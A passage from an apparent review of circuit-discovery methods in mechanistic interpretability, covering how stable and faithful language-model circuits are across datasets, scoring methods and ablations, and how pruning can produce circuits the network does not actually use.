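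The circuits were also very small. In Méloux and colleagues' comparison of settings, the Instruct model's circuits had between 3 and 33 edges. Replacing one edge in a circuit of seven lowers the overlap to 6/8, or 0.75. GPT-2 small had perfect overlap on subject–verb agreement because its circuit in the settings comparison had only one edge. Many of the other circuits were poor, such as the Instruct model's IOI circuits, which disagreed with the model on about 70% of prompts. The results are therefore weak evidence of how stable a faithful circuit of several hundred edges would be.

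Changing the search settings had an even larger effect than changing the data. Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging and ablation on the Instruct model. On Greater-Than, six of the seven circuits matched the model almost equally well, giving a different output on 19–20% of prompts. But one of those six had an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit.

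Méloux and colleagues also varied the data and the settings together for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, which produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and 44 appeared in at least half. The most common edge, from one of the last MLPs to the output, appeared in 91.5%. The circuits seem to share a core and differ in their other edges. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that overlap could hide such a core, since marginal and essential edges contribute equally to it.

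They recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Of the eight combinations in the table, only the one with a single-edge circuit meets that minimum.

### A scoring method that depends less on the sample

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variance. Resampling variance is the change in the circuit when the search uses new prompts from the same templates. Rephrasing variance is the change in the circuit when the prompts are reworded. Sample-wise variance is the variation in a single circuit's faithfulness from one prompt to the next, which can be large.

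They trace part of the resampling variance to a flaw in EAP-IG, which multiplies the total change in an edge's signal by the average gradient along the path between the two prompts. Every part of the path gets the same weight, even if the signal hardly moves in one part and jumps in another. Their own method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies the change at each step by the gradient at that step:

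CEAP score = sum over steps *k* of gradient(*k*) · ( *a*(*k*+1) − *a*(*k*) )

where *a*(*k*) is the signal on the edge at step *k*. An example adapted from their proof has two edges, A and B, whose effects on the score simply add up:

| Part of the path | Change in A | Gradient for A | Change in B | Gradient for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Middle third | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
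| Last third | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The true effect of A is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 0.67, and that of B is 1. EAP-IG gives A a score of 5/3 × 2/3, or 1.11, because it counts A's large movement in the middle, where the gradient is zero. It gives B the correct score of 1, so it wrongly ranks A above B, whereas CEAP gets both effects right.

Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the score is a sum of separate contributions like these. The proof does not guarantee the right order in a real network, where edges feed into one another. They therefore compared CEAP with EAP-IG on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and searched separately for each template. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

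Faithfulness matters here too, because a method that always returned the same edges would have a perfect overlap and be useless. CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, without a consistent advantage. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch described earlier. Both methods score edges while the whole network is responding to the input, but a faithfulness test ablates most of the edges.

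### Different sentence patterns, different edges

Even with better scoring, circuits still vary when prompts are rephrased, and Wu and colleagues attribute this variation to the network itself. They used CEAP to find a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts, which followed a variety of sentence templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. They report that circuits also differed by template on IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

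This seems to conflict with the high overlaps Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing. But they did not paraphrase the prompts for the agreement task, which had the clearest split, and they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. A search that averages over a mixture of templates can return much the same edges each time, even if no single prompt uses all of them.

A circuit found with one prompt may work poorly on another, even when both test subject-verb agreement. Wu and colleagues found a circuit of 712 edges for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and one of 754 edges for "The teachers the parent", the beginning of a sentence such as "The teachers the parent likes are here". Their overlap was 0.126, or about 164 shared edges. On the teachers prompt, the intact network gave the right verb form a probability 12 percentage points higher than the wrong one. The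 prompt's own circuit kept 7 points of this lead, but with the senators circuit the wrong form led by 22 points. The teachers circuit transferred much better, preserving 26 points of the network's 35-point lead on the senators prompt.

Wu and colleagues say that the senators circuit pushed the network in the opposite direction, and they see this as a warning for anyone hoping to steer a model by adjusting its circuits. The figures are also consistent with a milder reading. The corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", requires the other verb form, so if the circuit carried no useful signal, the network would be left with the corrupted values and would still favour the wrong form.

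The templates also differ in the position of the noun that the verb agrees with. In "The teachers the parent", that noun is the last word, so the noun's number is already available at the position where the network predicts the verb. In the senators prompt, attention heads have to move the number there from the beginning of the sentence. This difference may explain some of the split between templates.

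Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because a task can be phrased in countless ways. However, the number of circuits could still be limited. The agreement templates formed only two groups, and a search that covered both would have covered most of the variation in this experiment. In practice, it is hard to know which groups exist before testing them.

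They also tested whether training a model with most of its weights at zero makes it use one circuit for all templates. On a task of closing a quotation mark in Python code, the overlap between circuits for different templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 as the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a similar amount, which suggests that the sparser models may reuse the same few parts for every task. Ordinary models had an overlap between templates of about 0.37, so sparsity had not made the models use one circuit for all templates.

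### When an extreme score comes from the denominator

Miller and colleagues had found that a circuit that is faithful on average can have absurd scores on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that this sample-wise variance is mostly harmless. They measure unfaithfulness as the distance of normalised faithfulness from 1:

unfaithfulness = | 1 − (change in the circuit's output) / (change in the network's output) |

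If the network's output changes by 0.01 from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and the circuit's changes by 0.21, unfaithfulness is 20, although the two changes differ by only 0.20. If the network's output changes by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.50, the difference is larger, at 0.30, but unfaithfulness is only 0.375.

Mixing prompts in the search is not the main cause of the extreme values. Wu and colleagues still found them when they gave every prompt its own circuit of about 800 edges. On one agreement prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges and rose to around 80 with a larger circuit. Across prompts, unfaithfulness tended to be higher where the network's output changed little, while the plain difference between circuit and network tended to be larger where the output changed a lot. One would expect this pattern if the denominator produces the extreme values.

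Wu and colleagues also identify a cause inside the network, which they call selective contribution scaling. When a prompt has a stronger effect on the output, the most important edges account for most of the increase, and the many weak edges contribute about as much as before. On a prompt with a small effect, a circuit of the same size therefore really does capture a smaller share of that effect. They recommend the ratio of means, which gives such prompts little weight. This is reasonable for judging a circuit as a whole, but it makes failures on those prompts harder to see.

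### Looking for the worst ordinary prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used KL divergence to look for the prompts on which three published circuits do worst. Division by a small number cannot explain a failure on this measure. For each task, they sampled 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts from the usual templates, with nothing designed to confuse the network, and ran the circuit on all million combinations.

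| Circuit | Average KL divergence | 99th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

A divergence of 14.64 would result if the network were certain of an answer that the circuit gave a probability of less than one in two million.

The Greater-Than circuit performed best. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the network's. Its errors occurred when the clean prompt had a late year, such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, and the corrupted prompt had an early one, such as 01, which allows nearly all of them.

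The other two circuits failed in unexpected ways. Many of the worst IOI prompts involved a romantic object, either a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The dataset has only eight possible objects, so the circuit might also fail on others. In seven of the ten worst Docstring cases, the corrupted prompt was the same function definition, with a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file", although the word did not occur in the clean prompt.

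These failures depend partly on how the test pairs the prompts. In the original IOI data, a clean prompt and its corrupted version differ only in the names, but here they could also differ in the object and the place. The ablated components then supply information about another sentence, which is the spoofing Li and Janson describe. The "file" error looks like an example. This pairing probably also contributes to the high averages. Still, if the components outside a circuit had no influence on the task, the source of their values would not matter. The test therefore shows that the IOI and Docstring circuits leave out components that can change the answer, but it is less clear how much those components contribute when the network runs normally.

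A random sample can miss rare failures, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many prompts are needed to put a limit on them. The 96th percentile of the sampled divergences can serve as an upper limit on the true 95th percentile. This limit is too low only if at least 96% of the sampled values fall below the true 95th percentile. Each value has a 95% probability of doing so, so the binomial distribution gives the chance that the limit is too low. With 1,282 independent samples, the limit holds with 95% confidence. A similar limit on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence and a smaller margin, requires 31,236 samples.

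These numbers are far below 890,000 because the circuit is fixed before the test. However, no such sample can put a bound on the worst case, because a failure that occurs once in a million prompts will usually not show up among 31,236 prompts.

### A circuit that works in sentences the search did not use

A circuit found on one template sometimes carries over to others. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B and found a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject register whether it is plural, the head carries this information to the end of the prompt, and eight neurons there influence the verb's form.

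Yao and colleagues ran the search on 400 pairs of prompts from a single template, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". They selected most of the neurons with a gradient method similar to EAP, added a few by hand, and then removed three that made little difference.

They tested the circuit with two measures based on *G*, the logarithm of the ratio of the right verb form's probability to the wrong form's. Necessity is the share of *G* that disappears when the circuit's activations are replaced with averages. Sufficiency is the change in *G* when the circuit gets its activations from the prompt with the other form of the subject, as a share of the change when the whole prompt is exchanged. On new prompts from the original template, *G* was 3.48. Inserting averages lowered it to 0.76, so necessity was (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78%. Inserting the other prompt's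 activations lowered it to −2.29, and exchanging the whole prompt gives −3.48, so sufficiency was (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83%.

| Type of sentence | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template used in the search | "The guard near the doctors" | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause, noun as subject | "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause, noun as object | "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
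| No words in between | "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | "The origins of Imagism" | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked with nouns and verbs that the search had not used, and after most other changes to the template. The changes tested included added adjectives, an introductory phrase such as "At the office", and a longer phrase between subject and verb.

These results are compatible with the separate groups of circuits in GPT-2 small. The senators and teachers circuits had low overlap, but the 164 edges they shared could include a small common mechanism. The table also shows the lowest necessity for the template in which the subject is the last word, where the model does not have to move the subject's number to a later position. But the two studies used different models and different tests. Yao and colleagues intervened on the circuit and left the rest of the network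 running, which is less demanding than a faithfulness test. They do not claim that their circuit is complete, because another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about the subject.

The circuit failed only when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Yao and colleagues included this test to see whether the last eight neurons depend on the kind of word that ends the prompt. The circuit works after "liked" in the relative clause, so these neurons don't simply need a noun there.

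## How a search can build a circuit the network does not use

A circuit can score well because the network relies on it. But ablating the rest of the network can also produce a high score, by creating an ability the full network lacks or a different way of doing something it already does. This can happen because the components of a neural network often work against one another, as the Negative Name Mover Heads do on IOI. Removing one side of such a conflict increases the other side's effect on the output.

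### An ability created by deletion

Suppose a network has to tell prompt A from prompt B. It adds the outputs of three components and answers "A" if the sum is positive and "B" if it is negative.

| | Output on A | Output on B |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | +1 | −1 |
| Component 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Component 3 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Whole network | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Component 1, others set to zero | +1 | −1 |
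| Component 1, others set to their means | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| Component 1, others taken from the other prompt | +2.2 | −1.8 |

The whole network outputs "A" for both prompts. Component 1 alone gives the right answer to both, so a search that rewards right answers will keep it and delete component 2. All three kinds of ablation allow this result. Resample ablation even widens the gap between the two outputs, because the value that component 2 takes from the other prompt points in the same direction as component 1.

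Researchers often test whether a circuit is necessary by ablating only that circuit. Here, zero-ablating component 1 leaves −0.8 on A and +1.2 on B, so both answers are wrong. Accuracy falls from 50% to 0%, and the circuit passes the test.

KL divergence would expose this circuit, since the network gives the same output on both prompts and the circuit does not. It is less likely to expose an unused circuit when the network does the task by another route. Suppose component 2 reads the output of component 1 and reverses its sign, and a new component 4 contributes +1 on A and −1 on B. The network now outputs +1.2 and −0.8. Under zero ablation, a circuit of components 1 and 3 gives the same outputs, so its KL divergence is zero. But ablating component 1 in the whole network changes nothing, because component 2 then has nothing to reverse, whereas ablating component 4 leaves the network unable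 to do the task. The search could have returned components 3 and 4 instead, which score the same. Component 1 resembles the edges that Bhaskar and colleagues found to affect a finished circuit but not the whole network, although they suspected that this was because the circuit lacked backup components.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) describe the general problem in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. If a search only tests the network with everything outside the circuit removed, it can delete two parts whose effects cancel out and so count both as unimportant. Braun and colleagues count both as important, because removing either one alone would change the output.

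### Masks on untrained networks

Three components can be combined in only a few ways, but a large network has so many possible combinations that some will work by luck. Suppose 1,000 components have learned nothing about the task, and each pushes the difference between A and B up or down by 0.1 at random. Their total will usually lie between −6 and +6, and it is as likely to favour the wrong answers as the right ones. Keeping only the components that push upwards, about 500 of them, gives a difference of about +50. Keeping just 30 of those gives +3.

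A real task is harder, because the same components have to push the output the right way on many different prompts. But selection can still achieve a good deal, even in a network that has learned nothing. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found masks that turn an untrained network with random weights into a working image classifier. Accuracy reached 86% on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 41% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs), compared with about 10% for guessing among the ten classes in each set. The random weights contain no information about digits or photographs, so the masked network's ability comes entirely from the choice of which weights to delete. Zhou and colleagues therefore describe masking as behaving like training.

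In Cao and colleagues' controls on BERT, masks on layers with random weights did much better at identifying parts of speech than at parsing, which is harder. The gap between results on digits and photographs also suggests that selection alone works best on easy tasks. This is a concern for circuit discovery, which mostly uses easy tasks, such as choosing between two names or two verb forms.

These experiments masked weights, which gives a search many more gates than a graph of heads and MLPs does. They show that a good score after fitting a mask does not rule out the possibility that a circuit is an artefact, though they do not show that any particular circuit in a trained network is one.

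### How OpenAI pruned its weight-sparse models

The question became more pressing in November 2025, when OpenAI researchers published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. To make circuits small enough for people to understand completely, Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron could exchange information with only a few others.

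Their nodes are much smaller than heads and MLPs. Each node is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or a single entry that a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. The researchers wrote 20 tasks that require choosing between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark.

To find a circuit, they give each node a trainable number between −1 and 1. If the number is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise the program replaces its output with the node's average over the training text, on every prompt and at every token position. As in DiscoGP, the gate is never half-open when the model runs. The loss is

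loss = cross-entropy on the task + *c* · number of nodes kept

where *c* sets the price of a node. Cross-entropy is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the right answer. The target of 0.15 therefore corresponds to a probability of about 86%. The loss rewards right answers, and the intact model's own predictions do not appear in it. This is the kind of score that component 1 could exploit in the first example.

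Two further steps give the search more freedom. The pruned circuits were often badly calibrated, so Gao and colleagues fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits. A logit lead of 0.1 gives the right answer a probability of 52%, but multiplying the lead by 20 raises the probability to 88%. They say it is unclear whether this step is principled in general. They also tuned the settings for each combination of model and task in 32 rounds of eight pruning runs, 256 runs in all. They report that the results usually started poor and improved dramatically.

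The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with a similar loss on the training text. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP detect an opening quotation mark and its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. Trained masks also gave much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by a gradient estimate. Training may search better, but it may also exploit the score, because a trained mask can adapt to the ablation, while a gradient estimate measures each node's effect in the intact model.

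### Evidence and concessions from OpenAI

Gao and colleagues validated their circuits with two checks. Mean-ablating everything outside a circuit preserved its performance, and ablating only the circuit severely impaired the model. The three-component example also passes both checks.

A test on brackets is more convincing. In one model, the circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal from the opening brackets over the whole context. If the model works this way, a long list should dilute the signal, and the model should fail to detect that the list is nested. The unpruned model did fail on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability, and the search had not optimised for this prediction. But the test supports only one circuit, which the researchers had also simplified by hand.

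They concede that mean ablation is not a perfect measure of faithfulness and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that researchers at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, introduced in 2022. Causal scrubbing makes two demands:

- If an explanation treats two values of a node as meaning the same thing, exchanging them should not affect performance.
- If it treats a node as irrelevant, any value that the node takes on ordinary text should do in its place.

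Mean ablation uses only one replacement value, the average, so passing it is much easier than meeting the second demand. In early experiments, the second demand was much harder to satisfy even on its own. Gao and colleagues met the first demand on some tasks but not all.

They still defend mean ablation, arguing that an unfamiliar state should harm a network's performance much more often than it helps. If so, mean ablation might make a good circuit look worse but would seldom make a bad one look good. This is reasonable to expect of an ablation chosen at random. But a search tries a great many ablations and keeps the one with the best score, so it can find the rare ones that help.

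### A replication on three language tasks

Jacob Drori tested this possibility in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026). Drori trained four two-layer transformers on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. One was dense, with 1.4 million parameters. The other three were wider but sparse, with 1 in 64, 1 in 200 and 1 in 500 weights nonzero, and had between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero parameters. Drori's pruning closely followed OpenAI's method, except that it used zero ablation.

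| Task | Example | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun matching | "when leo ran to the beach," | "he" |
| Simplified IOI | "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" | "her" |
| Question marks | "why do you want that key" | "?" instead of "." |

OpenAI's main result mostly held. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. On the question mark task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. In one IOI circuit, an attention head attends most strongly to the beginning of the prompt and picks up the gender of the first name. If the name is female, a node in the head's output lowers the logit for "him".

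Drori then looked for signs that these tidy explanations described the pruned model better than the original one.

One test used an arbitrary task that a model would have no reason to learn. The correct next word was "is" after a prompt with a male name and "when" after one with a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability above 95% for the correct word. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Drori finds the difference somewhat reassuring but thinks 30 nodes is still very few.

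Needing fewer nodes is some evidence of a real mechanism, because there are fewer small circuits and so fewer chances for the search to succeed by luck. But even 10 nodes leave an enormous choice. A model with 10,000 nodes has about 10^33 possible circuits of 10 nodes, and more than 10^87 of 30 nodes. The nonsense circuit probably also used something the model had already learned. The model distinguishes male from female names to choose pronouns, so pruning may only have had to connect that information to the wrong words, which is easier than building a classifier from random weights.

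A second piece of evidence comes from a pronoun circuit that uses a single attention head. In the original model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of the query or key nodes that produce this pattern, so in the pruned model the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because it keeps only value nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. The head averages over the whole prompt, but only the name contributes much.

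Drori argues that the original model could not have worked this way. The circuit includes a head that carries the right information but omits the step that determines where the head attends. Under a faithfulness score, this omission counts as an improvement because the circuit does the same task with fewer nodes.

### Nodes that change their role

Some nodes behaved differently after pruning, which matters because researchers usually interpret a node by looking at what activates it. Drori gives three examples:

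| Circuit | In the pruned model | In the original model |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, layer 0 | negative on female names | positive on male names |
| IOI, layer 1 attention output | tracks the gender of the first name | at the last token, does not depend on the first name |
| Question marks, layer 1 MLP output | negative on questions, near zero otherwise | at the last token, does not distinguish questions |

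The layer 0 node is the weakest of the three cases. Its value is higher for male names than for female names both before and after pruning, so the change may be little more than a constant shift on names. The other two nodes are stronger cases because they provide the information that determines the answer in the pruned model, but do not carry that information in the original model at the point where it has to answer. They therefore cannot have the same function in both models.

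A search can build a circuit the network does not use because, under ablation, the components inside the circuit recompute their outputs from altered inputs. A label that accurately describes a node in the circuit may therefore be wrong for that node in the full network. Comparing the node's activations in the two is an easy check that needs no further ablation.

Drori also tried a more general check. It ranked the model's nodes by how much ablating each one raised the loss, then counted how many of the top 20 or so appeared in the circuit. Every circuit examined did badly. But the missing nodes often had dense activations with no recognisable meaning, and Drori suspects that many only keep the activations in their usual range, much as a constant would. A circuit without them could still describe the part of the computation that chooses the answer, so this check may be too demanding.

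### One hundred searches and two rules

The most direct comparison between circuit and model used prompts that the search had not covered. In every IOI prompt for the search, the two people had opposite genders. Two rules therefore give the right pronoun:

- Match the gender of the first name.
- Choose the opposite of the second name's gender.

In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", both rules give "him". If both people are male, the first rule still gives "him", but the second gives "her".

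Drori ran the pruning 100 times on the sparse model with 1.3 million nonzero weights, changing only the random starting values of the mask and the order of the data, and analysed the 77 runs that reached a loss below 0.15. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on opposite-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender prompts, so it must mainly follow the first rule. Many of the 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts because they had kept only the second rule.

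This is partly overfitting to the type of prompt. Including same-gender prompts in the search would have penalised the second rule, and anyone who thought of both rules in advance could have added such prompts. When researchers do not know the alternative rules for a task, they cannot choose prompts that distinguish between them.

The result also goes further than the earlier examples of circuits that fail on new sentence patterns, where the network might really use different edges for different patterns. In this case the network handles both kinds of prompt fairly well, but the circuit follows a rule that would make the network fail on one of them. The second rule may still have a small influence in the network that the first rule normally overrides, which would be consistent with the network's lower score on same-gender prompts. If so, pruning could have removed the first rule and left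 a circuit that follows only the second.

The circuits from different runs all reached a low loss on the prompts used in the search, but some generalised to same-gender prompts and others failed on them completely. A single run would not have shown this variation.

### Cancellation and rescaling

A commenter on Drori's post, who works on splitting a network's weights into simpler parts, had seen similar results and attributed them to cancellation. In a large graph, a search can choose which important nodes to ablate so that the effects of ablating them cancel out and the circuit gives the right answer. On this account, the circuit's ability depends as much on which nodes are removed as on which are kept. The commenter proposes letting an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate. The explanation is plausible, and the three-component example shows that cancellation can work,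 but Drori did not measure how much it contributed to the pruned circuits.

Drori investigated another way a search can build such a circuit, through layer normalisation. The network divides the residual stream's vector by a measure of its overall size before each component reads it, and again before computing the logits. If pruning makes the vector smaller, the network divides it by a smaller number, which amplifies whatever is left.

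Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.1 to the direction that favours the right answer, and the stream has a size of 10:

- Original model: 50 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.5
- Circuit with two of these nodes, where the size has fallen to 0.4: 2 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.5
- The same circuit, still divided by 10: 2 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.02

With the smaller divisor, two nodes appear to have the same effect as 50. Drori found that the final residual stream was indeed smaller in the pruned models.

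To stop the amplification, Drori ran the original model on each batch of prompts, stored the numbers it divided by, and used them in the pruned model. With these numbers fixed, a circuit needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. Rescaling was therefore a good part of why the earlier circuits had seemed to need so few nodes.

Circuits found with frozen normalisation generalised better to same-gender prompts in the model with 1.3 million nonzero weights but, to Drori's surprise, worse in the one with 0.5 million. Chance may have played a part, because Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and then used them for all 100 runs. Unlucky settings would have affected every run, so the 100 runs are weaker evidence about the difference between the two models than 100 separately tuned runs would be.

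The two routes also cause different faults. With rescaling, the kept nodes can belong to the mechanism the network uses, but the circuit omits the many others that do the same work. With cancellation, the kept nodes may do something that the network normally prevents. Drori considers freezing normalisation the right choice in principle but acknowledges that it does not fully solve the problem. This may be partly because freezing prevents amplification but still lets a search delete nodes that oppose the ones it keeps.

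### Zero ablation and the lottery-ticket objection

Drori's experiments do not directly test the circuits that Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published, because Drori changed the method. Zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation at the same loss, so Drori used it for the rest of the project. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. The change is itself an example of the problem, because Drori chose an ablation that improved the score.

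It is hard to tell how much the change mattered. Another commenter was surprised by the difference in circuit size, having generally found the opposite in experiments with colleagues, so zero ablation may give smaller circuits only in some models or on some tasks. Mean ablation can also produce artefacts. In the three-component example, component 2's average output over the two prompts is zero, so mean ablation removes its opposing effect as completely as zero ablation does.

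A commenter also objected to the comparison with random networks, asking whether the masks on those networks were simply another case of the lottery ticket hypothesis. This hypothesis, from research on network compression, holds that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that can learn a task about as well as the whole. The commenter argued that anyone who searches through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but that examining a screw can still reveal something about its purpose.

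The commenter accepted the correction that lottery-ticket subnetworks are still trained after selection, whereas the masked random networks work without any training of their weights. Finding a subnetwork that is easy to train is much less remarkable than finding one that already works.

Part of the objection still holds after the correction. The search chooses among parts that training has shaped, so a circuit found in a trained network is more likely to correspond to something real than one found in a random network. The masks on random networks indicate how well selection can do without that structure. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network, as Cao and colleagues did, would show how much of a circuit's score could come from selection alone.

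### From two-layer models to larger ones

Drori's experiments show that a method can return small, readable circuits that misdescribe the model. One clear case is enough to show this, and a small model makes it easier to inspect individual nodes and repeat a search 100 times. The experiments do not show how often this happens in larger models, or even in OpenAI's, most of which had eight layers and were trained on code. Drori also stresses that the results concern the pruning method and provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea.

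A search on a larger model could be more or less likely to build a circuit the network does not use. Larger models contain more components, so the search has more combinations to choose from. But researchers usually divide large models more coarsely, into heads and MLPs, and often take replacement values from matched prompts, which disturb the network less than zeros do. Edge Pruning also rewards agreement with the network's predictions instead of right answers. This protects against circuits that are better at the task than the network, but not against circuits that compute the same predictions in a different way.

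Braun and colleagues found similar artefacts in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into simple parts, about 10,000 of which were active in the whole model, and searched for the parts that matter to a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search without special precautions found a circuit of six parts that raised this probability to 0.895.

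The circuit was easy to interpret. One pathway carried information about the princess's gender forward, and the other responded to "lost" and promoted a pronoun. The circuit also worked when "lady" replaced "princess". But the rise in probability suggests that the circuit is unfaithful, since a faithful circuit should match the model's probability, not exceed it. Braun and colleagues explain that the six parts are enough to produce "her" but don't suppress the pathways that would predict other words. When an adversary chose which of the other parts to remove, the probability fell below 0.0005.

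Their second example resembles the missing attention pattern in Drori's pronoun circuit. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Removing the outputs of one attention layer at the last position lowers this to 0.015, so the model clearly depends on them. Removing the same outputs from a pruned circuit leaves the probability at almost exactly 1, as long as all parts outside the circuit are also switched off. Anyone testing only the pruned circuit would have concluded that the model did not need this attention layer.

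A post by the *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* team argues that the findings cast doubt on the circuits found by most other methods. The examples show that the problem is not confined to two-layer models or to masks with millions of gates. But each search had to reproduce only one prediction on one prompt, so a lucky combination was much more likely to succeed than it would be with a loss averaged over hundreds of prompts. The examples are therefore stronger evidence about explanations of single predictions than about circuits for a whole task.

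The risk should also be greater when a search optimises the score of the pruned network more directly. Drori expects attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a particular prompt, to be more faithful for this reason, but has not tested it. The same reasoning applies to EAP. In the three-component example with A as the clean prompt, EAP estimates the effects of replacing components 1 and 2 as −2 and +2. These tie when ranked by absolute value, so a circuit with room for both components would keep both and, like the network, fail to distinguish the prompts.

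## Different circuits with the same score

Even when a circuit contains only parts that the network uses, another circuit may have the same score. In the earlier example where the score is min(*a* + *b*, 1), either of two edges is enough to produce the answer. ACDC deletes the first edge it tests and keeps the other. The two possible circuits have the same size and score, but no edge in common.

The Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small are a milder case of redundancy, because they take over the copying only when the main heads fail. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation after ablating important heads or layers, and named it the hydra effect. Other redundant routes are active at the same time. Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues in which several pathways in Llama-2 7B wrote the answer during step-by-step reasoning, each drawing on a different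 part of the text.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* sorts edges by how the signals that enter a component combine. An AND gate needs all its signals, an OR gate needs only one, and in an ADDER gate each signal contributes separately. With two signals, the gates behave as follows:

| Gate | Output with both signals | With one | With neither | Corrupting one edge in a clean run | Restoring one edge in a corrupted run |
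|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | falls by 1 | no change |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | no change | rises by 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | falls by 1 | rises by 1 |

Corrupting edges one at a time misses OR edges, while restoring them one at a time misses AND edges. Running both searches finds all three types and tells them apart. An edge belongs to an AND gate if only the corrupting search finds it, an OR gate if only the restoring search finds it, and an ADDER gate if both do. This works only if the two searches keep about the same number of edges. If the corrupting search keeps many more, some ADDER edges will look like AND edges.

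Most methods only corrupt edges. This suits a search for small faithful circuits, because the smallest faithful circuit needs every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. ACDC and trained masks usually keep one edge per OR gate, as in the min(*a* + *b*, 1) example, while EAP tends to miss OR gates entirely.

The researchers changed ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning to work in both directions. Edge Pruning's new loss, for example, also requires corrupting only the circuit's edges to have the same effect as corrupting the whole network. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, the new circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones of the same size, and removing them did more damage. The OR gates in ACDC's IOI circuits almost always joined edges from heads with the same function, as one would expect if the redundancy were real.

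Searching in both directions also made the circuits vary less over 30 random seeds. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the average number of edges on which two circuits differed fell by about 90 with Edge Pruning, 22 with ACDC and 5 with EAP. In Bhaskar and colleagues' tests, Edge Pruning circuits typically had an overlap of 60%, and two circuits of 1,000 edges with that overlap differ on 500 edges. If the overlap was similar here, the improvement for Edge Pruning was modest, at less than a fifth of the disagreement.

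### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether a mechanism is identifiable, meaning that only one mechanism meets the usual criteria for a good explanation. A language model has far too many circuits to check them all, so they trained small multilayer perceptrons on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are true or false.

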